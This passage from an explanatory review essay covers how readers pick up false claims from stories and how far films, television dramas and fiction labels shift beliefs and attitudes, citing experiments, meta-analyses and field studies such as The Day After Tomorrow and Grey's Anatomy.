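| Corrected errors | 8.6% | 10.2% |

Both tasks eliminated leakage, measured as the difference between the rates of mistakes after false and true claims. Rapp and colleagues write that readers' use of the misinformation never disappeared completely, because students in every group still made some mistakes after false claims. But they made about as many after true claims.

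The students who corrected errors spent about 24 minutes on the story, compared with about 20 for those who read normally. Correcting errors still helped when Rapp and colleagues controlled for reading time, so the extra time does not explain the benefit. It also did not make the students suspicious of everything, since they marked about two-thirds of the false claims but only about 9% of the true ones.

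The tasks seem to have worked by getting students to notice particular errors. Students who corrected errors went on to misjudge 4% of the false claims they had marked and 27% of the ones they had missed. For those who highlighted errors, the figures were 2% and 23%. Rapp and colleagues conclude that readers benefit only from the errors they catch, and that a critical attitude is not enough.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A student is most likely to catch an error about something she knows well, and she would probably have judged that topic correctly anyway. The large gap between marked and missed claims therefore partly reflects what students already knew. The comparison between the three groups doesn't have this problem, because students were randomly assigned to them. We can therefore be more confident that the tasks helped than that they helped only with the marked claims.

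The highlighting results also seem to conflict, since highlighting removed leakage in Rapp's experiment but increased it in Eslick's. This may be because Rapp's students had to choose what to highlight, which meant comparing each claim with what they knew, while Eslick's readers could see the highlighting without making that comparison. The two experiments also used different claims and tests, so this explanation needs a direct comparison using the same story.

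### Naming the error

Checking from memory works only for people who already know the answer. History students often don't, and teachers like to show them films. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler and three colleagues had people study accurate texts on historical topics and watch clips from feature films that agreed with the texts on some points and contradicted them on others. A week later, participants answered questions about the texts.

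One clip came from *Glory*, a film about a Black regiment in the American Civil War. It shows recruits who are mostly former slaves, but most of the regiment's soldiers were free men from Massachusetts and other Northern states. *Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that when a clip contradicted the text, people gave the film's version up to 50% of the time, even though they had also read the correct one. When the film and text agreed, the clips raised correct recall by about half.

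Before each clip, people received no warning, a general warning that such films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning about the error. Education Week (2009) reports that the participants were 54 undergraduates and gives an example of a specific warning: "the film presented it this way but it really happened like this". The general warning did not prevent the effect. The specific warning "substantially reduced" it, according to the published abstract. Butler said in the university's press release that the specific warning "completely negated" the effect, but the abstract's wording is the safer guide.

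A specific warning identifies the claim to doubt, but it also gives viewers the right answer. Some of the benefit might therefore have come from this extra chance to learn the answer, rather than from any change in how they watched the film.

A later study suggests that telling viewers the right answer helps. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) asked some viewers to watch for inaccuracies in the films. This did not reduce the number of errors they picked up, and they sometimes repeated even errors they had caught. When viewers received feedback about the inaccuracies, they repeated far fewer.

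Research on retracted information has similarly found that people often keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that a detailed warning about this tendency reduced it, while a general reminder that facts are not always properly checked before publication helped less. The detailed warning worked better when people also received a plausible alternative to the retracted explanation, but even then the effect did not disappear.

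### Labels on single claims

Labeling a claim "false" or "improbable" takes less work than correcting it, because it doesn't require explaining what is true. A label is also more precise than a general warning, because it identifies the specific claim. If readers came to believe falsehoods in fiction only because they couldn't tell which sentences to doubt, labels should prevent this.

Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, found that casting doubt on a statement may not stop it from seeming more true after people have seen it. People studied statements with qualifying words attached, then returned two days later to rate how true those statements and some new ones were. The qualifiers ranged from "certain" to "impossible" in the first study, and all of them cast doubt on their statements in the next three. People still rated the statements they had seen before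 as more likely to be true than the new ones.

In three further studies, the effect did not seem to depend on whether people remembered the labels, so forgetting, the usual explanation of the sleeper effect, probably does not account for it. Stanley and colleagues think that the statements were easier to read the second time, and that people took this ease as a sign of truth. If so, reminding people of the labels may not be enough to make them work.

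People who rate an "impossible" claim higher than a new statement don't necessarily believe it, because their rating could still be low. The experiments also didn't use stories. Still, "impossible" is a stronger signal than the word "novel" on a cover. If people's later judgements take no account of the stronger signal, knowing that a story is fiction is unlikely to protect them by itself.

People do better when they judge a statement themselves. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, list several studies, including Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh's *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, in which checking whether claims were true reduced the misinformation people took in. Judging statements when they first saw them also helped people in Gilbert's experiment with the imaginary glark.

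### Before or after the claim is in memory

Readers press a key or pencil in a correction while reading, so they can think of the right answer as they see the false claim. Rapp and colleagues propose that readers then remember the correction together with the claim, or that recalling the right answer once makes it easier to recall again. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a general warning after reading comes too late, because readers have already stored the claim without a correction.

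Distrust of a narrator may protect readers when they are tested rather than while they read. In the third narrator experiment, students read the story line by line on a screen. They spent no longer on false facts than on true ones, whoever the narrator was, so there is no sign that a non-credible Wanda made them stop and check. They may instead have thought of "the Atlantic" during the test, remembered that it came from her, and rejected it. But reading times can miss brief doubts, and the researchers leave the question open. If the protection depends on remembering Wanda, it should fade as students forget her. All three experiments tested students on the same day, so nobody knows whether it fades.

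A specific warning before a film could help a viewer recognise the error when it appears on screen, or she might miss it and remember the warning a week later. Scientific American's *We're Only Human* favours the first account, in which viewers label the film's version as false in memory. Feedback can also help after a viewer has noticed an error, and eyewitness research also suggests that later help can work. Higham and colleagues (2017) found that a specific warning after a misleading account, combined with a certain kind of memory test, could even leave people with a better memory of the original event.

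The timing of an intervention seems to matter less than whether it brings the right answer to mind. This fits the view that readers repeat familiar falsehoods mainly because they fail to use what they know. It fits less well with the idea that they are too trusting, since students who had read a warning had good reason to distrust the story but repeated its errors anyway.

However, people who had answered questions correctly two weeks before reading a story still repeated its errors, so recalling the right answer that far ahead is not enough. The title of a 2014 article in Duke University's list of Elizabeth J. Marsh's publications, *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, suggests that rereading the correct fact shortly beforehand protects people better than recalling it. A history teacher can have students do this for the one or two errors she knows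 about in a film, but someone reading a novel alone has only her own memory to check it against and would have to look up an obscure fact.

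## How much do stories change attitudes, and does calling them fiction matter?

On average, stories shift people's attitudes by a small to moderate amount. The shift seems about as large when researchers present a story as fiction as when they present it as fact, but it shrinks when they present it as a fake. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, and the effect in everyday settings is probably weaker.

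An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as distrust of psychiatric patients. It usually has no correct answer that a quiz could test, and a story can change it without containing a false sentence. In "Murder at the Mall", a story that psychologists have often used in research, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The story never states that such patients need closer supervision, but readers can easily draw that lesson from the plot. A reader who checked every fact might find nothing to correct and still finish the story more afraid of psychiatric patients. Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the direction a story suggests.

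### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories persuade through transportation, a state in which a reader's attention, imagery and feelings all focus on the story. They took the idea from Gerrig, who compared the reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns somewhat changed.

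Green and Brock suggest that an absorbed reader is less inclined to argue with what she reads. Events she has vividly imagined may also affect her in a similar way to her own experiences, and she may care about the characters enough to give their experiences and opinions extra weight. None of these effects requires the story to make an argument, and "Murder at the Mall" doesn't make one.

To measure transportation, Green and Brock asked readers how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", for a total score between 15 and 105. As a check, they rewrote the story so that a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles. Readers of this version scored 62 on average, compared with 74 for readers of the original murder story.

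In three experiments, 440 students read "Murder at the Mall". The more absorbed half gave answers more in line with the story. For example, they thought stabbings were more common and were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients. On restricting patients, the two halves differed by 8.5 points on a 120-point index in the first experiment and by about 3 points in each of the others.

These differences don't show that absorption changed anyone's attitude, because the researchers did not control who became absorbed. Someone who already feared violent strangers might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock tested this with 50 other students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. But 50 people are too few to rule out a modest link. More attentive readers might also have pictured the events better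 and been more likely to notice the lesson. And two of the 15 statements come close to measuring persuasion itself, because they are about whether the events are relevant to the reader's everyday life and whether they have changed it.

The same problem affects a finding about doubt. In the second experiment, students went back over the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half drew about 4 circles each, compared with about 10 for the less absorbed half. Green and Brock suggest that absorption reduces doubt, but noticing things that seem false may also make it harder to become absorbed.

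Researchers can separate cause from correlation only by changing how absorbed people are, which proved difficult. Asking students to immerse themselves like actors made no reliable difference to their absorption. Neither did asking them to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old. Some said they got caught up in the story and couldn't do the task.

The word search worked better in a fourth experiment, which used a less gripping story. In the story, a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe, but neither attacks the other, and a pilot rescues them. The researchers measured beliefs about loyalty and friendship on a scale from 1 to 7. 166 students read the story, either normally or while searching for hard words, and 135 others did not read it.

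| Group | Transportation (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's lesson (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
| Searched for hard words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Did not read the story | – | 4.50 |

The story shifted normal readers' beliefs by 0.36 points and the word-searchers' by only 0.15. This is better evidence that absorption matters, but the task may have done more than reduce absorption, because the word-searchers also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used another measure of how well students had understood the story. The experiment therefore shows that a distracting task can weaken a story's influence, but it is less clear that reduced absorption is the reason.

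### The average effect

A single story may be unusually persuasive, so researchers use meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion*, by Sun, Li and Wang, reviews 17 meta-analyses of persuasion through stories, published between 1997 and 2023. The average effects they report can mean different things, depending on the comparison group. If that group received no message, the average includes the effect of any information in the story. The average shows only what telling it as a story adds if the group received the same information in a leaflet or lecture.

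Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, estimated the effect of stories relative to control groups. They used correlations, where 0 means no relationship between seeing a story and agreeing with it, and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, though only five studies had measured behaviour.

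These numbers are hard to picture, but we can convert a correlation *r* into a difference between two equal groups:

difference = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

For attitudes, this gives 0.38 / 0.98, or about 0.39 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose 100 people have not seen a film about refugees, and 50 of them are more sympathetic to refugees than the group's average. If the film has a typical effect and attitudes follow a bell curve, about 65 of 100 viewers would be above that average. Most viewers would have been on the same side of it without the film.

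*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest and most recent of these meta-analyses, covering 377 findings from 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was 0.28 for attitudes, 0.32 for beliefs, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour. The average includes experiments in which stories failed to persuade, such as the *X-Files* experiment in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*.

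*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, nearly all on health, that compared how persuasive a story and a non-narrative message were, both immediately and after a delay of between one day and six months. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 after the delay.

The table converts the main estimates in the same way as the refugee example. Without any effect, the last column would be 50.

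| Estimate | Compared with | Difference in standard deviations | People per 100 above the comparison group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard, attitudes | Control group | 0.39 | 65 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, attitudes | No message or an unrelated one | 0.28 | 61 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all outcomes in the laboratory | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 63 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all outcomes in the field | No message or an unrelated one | 0.11 | 54 |
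| Oschatz and Marker, all outcomes, immediately | Non-narrative message | 0.14 | 56 |
| Oschatz and Marker, all outcomes, after a delay | Non-narrative message | 0.16 | 56 |

Stories have no clear advantage over other messages in changing beliefs, the outcome closest to the false facts in the quiz experiments. Oschatz and Marker found an immediate difference of only 0.02, and Rahmani and colleagues found 0.01 in the few experiments that made this comparison, though both estimates are imprecise. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. So when a story changes what people believe, much of the effect may come from the information in it, which could have had a similar effect in a leaflet.

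Transportation also explains little of the advantage stories have. In Oschatz and Marker's statistical model, stories absorbed people more than other messages did, but this accounted for about 0.01 of their immediate advantage, compared with 0.13 from everything else. The model had little statistical power, and some studies measured absorption only partially, so the true share could be larger. But the result does not support treating transportation as the main reason stories persuade.

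### How far to trust the averages

Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when they find large effects, so this selection usually makes small published studies show larger effects than large ones. Rahmani and colleagues found almost no relationship between a study's precision and the size of its effect. Oschatz and Marker also found no clear sign of publication bias, although a test based on 14 studies has little chance of detecting it.

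This is reassuring, but the test can't detect every kind of selection. Researchers who measure six attitudes and emphasise the two that changed can inflate results in large studies too. One of Rahmani and colleagues' rules may also have raised their average. When it was unclear which way a story should shift attitudes, they recorded the size of the change and ignored its direction, so even random differences counted as persuasion. They don't report how often they did this, so we can't tell how much it affected the average.

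Participants may also work out what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just read about a murderous psychiatric patient, and is then asked whether such patients should go out unsupervised, can easily guess why. A control group that read something else doesn't solve this problem, because its members get no such hint. When Green and Brock asked readers of the murder story to list their thoughts, the readers wrote things like "Horrifying" and worried about Katie's sister, but hardly commented on the beliefs being measured. This is some evidence that they weren't thinking about the study's purpose, though they could still have guessed it once they saw the questions.

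Such guesses should matter less in field experiments, where people encounter a programme in conditions closer to ordinary life. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field. The field estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the laboratory average. The gap may also have other causes, since people in a laboratory have few distractions and the two kinds of experiment often tested different programmes. Whatever the cause, the laboratory figure is not a reliable estimate of how an evening of television affects its audience.

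Most of the findings also come from tests given immediately after the story. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations in immediate tests and 0.20 in tests given between a week and two years later. Because different studies contributed to each average, these figures are weaker evidence that effects last than they appear. Nearly all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline, so the growth over time that some psychologists report for false claims is not the usual pattern.

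Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories over other messages persists. Even if that is right, the effects of both could fade while the gap between them stayed the same. They also found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 standard deviations per day. They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it would add up to about 0.12, most of the advantage they found.

The newest estimates therefore strengthen the case that stories have some influence, including on behaviour, but make the typical effect in everyday life look smaller. They also suggest that a programme doesn't need an educational purpose to persuade. Programmes made mainly to entertain had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, and those designed to inform or persuade had an average effect of 0.23. However, researchers tested entertainment mostly in the laboratory, where effects tend to be larger,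 so the educational programmes might have done better under the same conditions.

### Fact, fiction and fake

Green and Brock also tested whether it matters what readers think they are reading. They told some students that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. None of these labels made a statistically significant difference to readers' absorption or to their measured beliefs.

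But about a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true. Among those who could, the label sometimes seemed to matter. In the second and third experiments, students who remembered that the story was factual scored about 10 points higher on the 120-point index of restrictions on psychiatric patients than those who remembered that it was fiction. The difference in the third experiment narrowly missed significance.

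This comparison could be misleading. A student who finds a fictional story convincing may later remember it as true, and the researchers would then exclude her from the fiction group. The remaining fiction readers would be the less convinced ones, even if the label had no effect.

In the experiment with the boy and the dog, students had to confirm that they understood the label before reading, and only 11 of 165 later got it wrong. The label still made no significant difference. However, the story's whole effect was only a quarter of a point, averaged over both ways of reading, and the margin of error for comparing the labels was about 0.2 points, so the fiction label could have removed much of the effect without the researchers detecting it.

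A later experiment is a better test because the story had a larger effect. Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, gave 186 British adults either a version of "Murder at the Mall" or an unrelated story. They introduced the murder story as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake, meaning an untrue story that its author had passed off as true. They measured how dangerous the participants thought psychiatric patients were. In a separate survey, they asked 135 students how trustworthy they expected each kind of story to be.

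| Introduction | Expected trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Absorption (1 to 7) | Belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 4.15 | 4.41 | 4.79 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.28 | 4.94 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| Unrelated story | – | 4.06 | 3.90 |

The students clearly distinguished fact from fiction when asked how much they would trust the story, but labeling it fiction did not make it measurably less persuasive. Because the groups were small, the label could still have reduced the story's effect by up to about a third, but it is unlikely to have removed most of that effect.

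Calling the story a fake roughly halved its effect compared with calling it fiction. Still, people who believed the author had lied ended up more wary of psychiatric patients than people who had read something else. The difference between fake and non-fiction was clear only among people who enjoy thinking hard. Appel and Malečkar attribute the fake's weaker effect partly to readers being less absorbed in it, because the gap between fiction and fake shrank by about a third when they adjusted for absorption. But this is only a correlation, as in Green and Brock's first three experiments, and readers may have become less absorbed because they had already decided not to believe the story.

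Two experiments found no sign that calling a story fiction makes it more absorbing. This counts against one possible explanation for the label's weak effect, which is that readers trust fiction less but are more absorbed by it. The students in the survey expected fiction to be more absorbing than non-fiction, but the people who read the murder story as fiction were no more absorbed than those who read it as fact. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result from a much larger experiment, in which 1,742 people were given one of four short stories online. Some read that the author was a columnist who writes about real events, and others that he was a writer who makes things up. The label had no significant effect on how long people spent reading, how absorbed they were or how much they liked the story.

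Earlier studies had found that people read a text faster, and remember its events better, if they think it comes from a newspaper rather than a novel. Hartung and colleagues suggest that those readers were responding to the kind of text they expected and their usual reasons for reading it, rather than to whether the events were real. Their own results show that fiction and fact can feel much the same to read, but they did not measure attitudes, so the results do not show that the two persuade equally well.

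Meta-analyses add little on whether calling a story fiction matters, because they compare different stories, not the same story under different labels. Braddock and Dillard describe their results on fictionality as mixed. *Can stories change us?*, a summary of their work by the consultancy The Decision Lab, reports that non-fiction significantly changed beliefs but not attitudes, while fiction significantly changed attitudes but not beliefs. These results may not reflect real differences between fiction and non-fiction, because two nearly equal averages can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. Oschatz and Marker found that, after a delay, fictional stories outperformed non-narrative messages by 0.08 standard deviations and non-fictional stories outperformed them by 0.11, so the two kinds of story differed very little.

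The murder story may also be a poor test of whether people discount fiction. It is adapted from a true account in *How We Die*, a book by the physician Sherwin Nuland, so even readers who thought it was fiction got a realistic description of something that had happened. A less plausible story might lose more of its influence when readers learn that it is made up.

Another, simpler reason the label might not help much is that readers learn from it that Katie's murder did not happen, but not that the lesson they draw from the story is wrong. A reader can accept that Katie never existed and still think that murders like hers happen. Even if she knew the murder was real, she would not know how often such attacks happen. To counter the lesson, a researcher could tell readers how rarely psychiatric patients attack strangers, much as viewers of the historical films learned from specific warnings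 what had really happened.

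## Have films and television dramas changed what the public believes?

Some films and television dramas have changed what the public believes, but the best evidence concerns narrow beliefs and short periods. In 2008 an episode of a hospital drama seems to have taught millions of Americans a medical fact, and about two-thirds of the gain in knowledge remained six weeks later. A climate disaster film left viewers more worried about climate change but less sure that it would happen. Little evidence supports several better-known claims, including the story that Orson Welles's radio drama about a Martian invasion caused mass panic.

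Real audiences are harder to study than people in a laboratory because they choose what to watch. If a film's viewers hold different beliefs from everyone else, they may have differed before they saw it, a problem known as self-selection. Researchers can avoid this by questioning the same people before and after they watch, but the news, or having already answered the same questions, might also change their answers. Randomly assigning people to films deals with both problems, but then they are watching because a researcher asked them to.

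The table lists the main cases, roughly from the strongest design to the weakest.

| Case | Design | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Films with political messages | Random assignment | People who watched a film without such messages |
| *Grey's Anatomy* and HIV in pregnancy | National surveys before and after the broadcast | Other regular viewers, a week earlier |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany and Britain | Surveys at the cinema before and after the film | The same people, before the film |
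| *JFK* and conspiracy beliefs | Surveys before and after the film | Filmgoers who had not yet seen it |
| *Argo*, *Zero Dark Thirty* and trust in government | Questions before and after the film | The same people, before the film |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, United States | National surveys | People who did not see the film |
| *CSI* and jurors | Surveys of people called for jury duty | People with different viewing habits |
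| *Zero Dark Thirty* and torture | Opinion polls | None |
| *The War of the Worlds* | Press reports, with ratings and surveys | None |

### A medical fact in a hospital drama

The Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a health-policy research organisation, worked with the writers of *Grey's Anatomy* to put a little-known fact about HIV and pregnancy into an episode (KFF, *Television as a Health Educator*, 2008). A woman with HIV learns that she is pregnant and asks for an abortion because she fears infecting the child. She is then told that, with treatment, she has a 98% chance of having a healthy baby. More than 17 million people watched the episode, although the storyline was minor and appeared only three times, each time briefly (Holtz, *Evidence-Based Television*, 2008).

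The researchers telephoned three separate national samples of regular viewers, one a week before the broadcast, one a week after it and one six weeks after it. Each sample had 500 people, according to *The Effectiveness of Placing Health Information in Popular TV Shows*, a summary by SIECUS, an American sex-education organisation. The summary also gives these results.

| | Week before | Week after | Six weeks after |
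|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the chance of a healthy baby | 15% | 61% | 45% |
| Agreed that it is irresponsible for a woman who knows she has HIV to have a baby | 61% | 31% | 47% |

The margin of error for a change between two surveys of this size is about 6 points, so chance can't explain these results. Self-selection can't easily explain them either, because all three surveys sampled regular viewers of the programme. There was no control group of non-viewers, so the surveys can't rule out the possibility that news coverage taught viewers the same fact. But the number who knew the answer quadrupled in two weeks, and only a very prominent story about HIV and pregnancy could have caused that.

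Benton's *Health Content in Entertainment Television* gives the foundation's estimate that more than eight million people learned the fact. The estimate applies the rise of 46 percentage points to the whole audience. The same calculation for the later survey gives about five million, since knowledge was still 30 points above its starting level. Both figures assume that everyone who watched that night learned as much as the regular viewers did.

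The change in attitude probably followed from the change in knowledge. Someone who thinks most of these babies will be infected has a reason to call the pregnancy irresponsible, and that reason largely disappears when she learns the risk is about 2%. Both measures then moved back by 16 points, which is about a third of the gain in knowledge but about half of the change in attitude. The samples are too small to show that the change in attitude faded faster.

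The fact was easy to learn from television because few people knew it, the characters repeated it, and viewers had probably heard little that contradicted it. The question was also fairly easy. The correct answer was a chance of more than 90%, according to CBS News' *Grey's Anatomy Raises Health Awareness*, so a viewer who remembered only that the odds were very good could still get it right.

The fact in this study was true, so the study did not test whether people pick up falsehoods. But viewers who had never heard the figure could not have checked it against their own knowledge, so they might have accepted a wrong one just as readily. The students came to doubt EpiPens after watching *Boston Legal*, and people in the quiz experiments learned true and false facts from stories at similar rates. Both findings suggest that this can happen.

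### Who buys a ticket

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and a new ice age begins within days. Climate scientists at the time thought a shutdown was possible, but not that it could freeze the northern hemisphere so quickly. The film mixed accepted science, contested science and invention. Researchers in three countries studied how it affected audiences.

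In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) reports on two national surveys in the United States, one a week before the film's release and another about three weeks after it. The later survey included extra viewers so that he could compare them with non-viewers. Among viewers, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers.

This gap could exist even if the film had no effect. Suppose that 730 of 1,000 Americans are already concerned about global warming. 83 of them see the film, along with 17 of the other 270, and nobody changes their mind. Then 83% of the viewers are concerned, and so are 647 of the 900 non-viewers, or 72%. In this example, concerned people are a little less than twice as likely as the others to see the film, and that difference alone produces the whole gap.

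Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences and still found that viewers were more worried about climate change than non-viewers and more convinced it was real. The adjustment makes self-selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since two people of the same age, education and party can differ in how much they care about the climate. About 36% of German filmgoers gave interest in the climate as a reason for seeing the film, although in a British survey only 5% said they were interested in films about climate change or the environment.

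Another of Leiserowitz's findings is harder to explain by self-selection. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. Most Americans at the time thought of climate change as slow warming, so probably few viewers already expected an ice age before they saw the film. The film is a more obvious source of this unusual idea than of general concern about the climate.

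Leiserowitz writes that the results show films can have social impact "at scale", but only about 10% of the population saw this one. Even if the film caused the entire 11-point gap in concern, it would have raised national concern by only about one point, too small a change for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

### More worried but less convinced

In Germany, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, questioned 1,118 people at cinemas in six cities just before and just after seeing the film. In Britain, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, did the same with 301 people at a cinema in Norwich. Both studies compared each person's answers before and after the film, so the results don't depend on how filmgoers differ from everyone else.

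| | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: global climate change is "very probable" | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany: climate change is dangerous for Germany | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Britain: concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Britain: likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |

After the film, people in both countries were more worried about climate change but thought it less likely. Both can be true because worry depends on how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Someone who has just watched a film about a plane crash may be nervous on her next flight without thinking that crashes have become more common. A researcher who asked only about worry would have concluded that the film helped convince people about climate change, and one who asked only about likelihood would have concluded the opposite.

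Most of the Germans who became less certain moved from "very probable" to "rather probable". The share who thought climate change improbable rose only from about 9% to 11%. Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. They suggest that people thought of climate change as gradual warming, saw a sudden ice age in the film, and began to doubt the whole idea.

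But the film may also have changed what people took "climate change" to mean. Someone who thought of warming the first time they were asked, and of Manhattan under ice the second time, could lower their probability without changing their mind about warming. The researchers could have checked this by asking separately about warming and an ice age.

The British results also suggest that some of the extra concern had little to do with the film's subject, because concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species rose too, although the film is about neither. Viewers may have become anxious about the environment in general, or may have been shaken by two hours of disaster. About 61% rated their concern about climate change the same before and after the film, while 26% became more concerned and 12% less.

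The clearest sign of leakage is that the film changed which dangers German viewers expected from climate change. After seeing it, the share who chose cold waves from a list of the most dangerous consequences rose by about 20 percentage points. Viewers chose heat, drought and species loss, none of which the film shows, less often. When Reusswig and colleagues asked for an example of what people had learned, 19% of the answers concerned the role of ocean currents and 15% sudden cold or a new ice age. So viewers picked up a real scientific idea along with the film's exaggeration of it.

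Few of them had taken the film literally. About 79% said it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. That was a reasonable judgement of the whole film, but it did not help them decide which parts to believe. One of the British viewers complained that he did not know "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

About four weeks later, the German researchers reached some of the viewers by telephone. Of the 99 who answered all three times, 48 had called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it, and 33 on the telephone. The loss of certainty therefore lasted at least a month in this group, though people who agree to a follow-up call may not be typical viewers. In Britain, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 viewers a month after the film, and some said their concern had faded as daily life took over. In the United States, Leiserowitz planned a third survey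 four months after the film to look for lasting effects, but he doesn't report its results separately in his essay.

These before-and-after studies had no control group, as Reusswig and colleagues acknowledge. People might have answered differently the second time because the first questionnaire had made them think about the subject. That could explain a small change in concern, but it is hard to see why it would make people pick waves of cold from the list.

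### Publicity around a release

A film also affects people who never see it, because newspapers and television programmes discuss it. In the weeks around the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, journalists, scientists and campaigners argued about its accuracy. Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to six websites about global warming and found that traffic was higher than usual from 10 days before the release to 19 days after it.

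This affects how we read the American surveys, because Leiserowitz's "before" survey took place about a week before the release, when public attention had already risen. If the publicity had already made people more concerned, comparing the surveys would understate its effect. Publicity can also narrow the gap between viewers and non-viewers by influencing people who don't see the film. But people who follow the coverage closely may be more likely to see it, which would widen the gap.

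Questioning people at the cinema door largely avoids this problem, because little news can reach them during the film. But it measures only the effect of watching the film on people who have already seen the trailers and perhaps read the reviews, so it misses the wider effect of the film and its publicity on the country.

To do that, a researcher would need some regions to get the film or episode later than others, for reasons unrelated to what people there believe. She could then survey both sets of regions while only one had seen it. National publicity would still reach everyone, but she could at least separate its effect from that of watching.

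### Films about politics

Oliver Stone's *JFK* (1991) dramatises the theory that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy. The psychologist Lisa Butler and colleagues surveyed people before and after they saw it. Robins and Post (1997), in an essay on the film, quote the finding that people who had seen it were significantly more likely to believe in the conspiracies it depicts. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies* reports that seeing the film also doubled viewers' level of anger and reduced their intentions to vote or give money to political campaigns.

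This is fairly good evidence that the film strengthened belief in a conspiracy, at least for a while, but not that Stone created the belief. A House committee had reported a probable conspiracy in 1979, twelve years before the film. An essay in the Los Angeles Times (1991), published before the release, describes the argument over *JFK* as part of a dispute that had run since the assassination.

Robins and Post argue that films like *JFK* mostly harden beliefs that people already hold. This could also explain why the *X-Files* episode failed to spread its conspiracy theory, if few of its viewers were already inclined to believe it. But average belief could rise after a film either because sceptics wavered or because believers became surer. To find out which, a researcher would have to record each person's view before and after the film.

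A government report can have effects similar to those of Stone's film. In *Government-Corroborated Conspiracies*, Calfano (2020) randomly assigned some people to read about the 1979 committee's finding. They became more prone to anger and searched more for information about the assassination. So viewers of *JFK* may have been reacting partly to the accusation itself, which would be disturbing in any form.

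*JFK* is also unusual as fiction because Stone uses real people's names and cuts between newsreel footage and black-and-white scenes he staged. A viewer may know that actors are playing the parts and still be unable to tell whether a particular shot is a record of 1963 or a reconstruction.

The evidence on more recent political thrillers is weaker. Pautz (2015) studied viewers of two films about American intelligence operations, *Argo* (the rescue of diplomats from Iran) and *Zero Dark Thirty* (the hunt for Osama bin Laden). About 25% of viewers changed their opinion of the government after watching.

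People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so that figure may be less substantial than it sounds. In the German study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, 56.1% of viewers called climate change extremely dangerous for humanity before the film and 56.5% afterwards. About 25% of viewers had changed their answers, but they moved in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled out.

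The direction of change is therefore more informative than the number of people who changed. In a summary of her research, *Films can have a major influence on how people view government* (2015), Pautz writes that most changes were towards greater trust and a better view of the government's performance. If viewers were merely answering inconsistently, about as many should have changed in one direction as in the other, so the films may have had some effect. The net effect could still be small. If 15 viewers in 100 became more positive and 10 became more negative, the net gain would be only 5 in 100.

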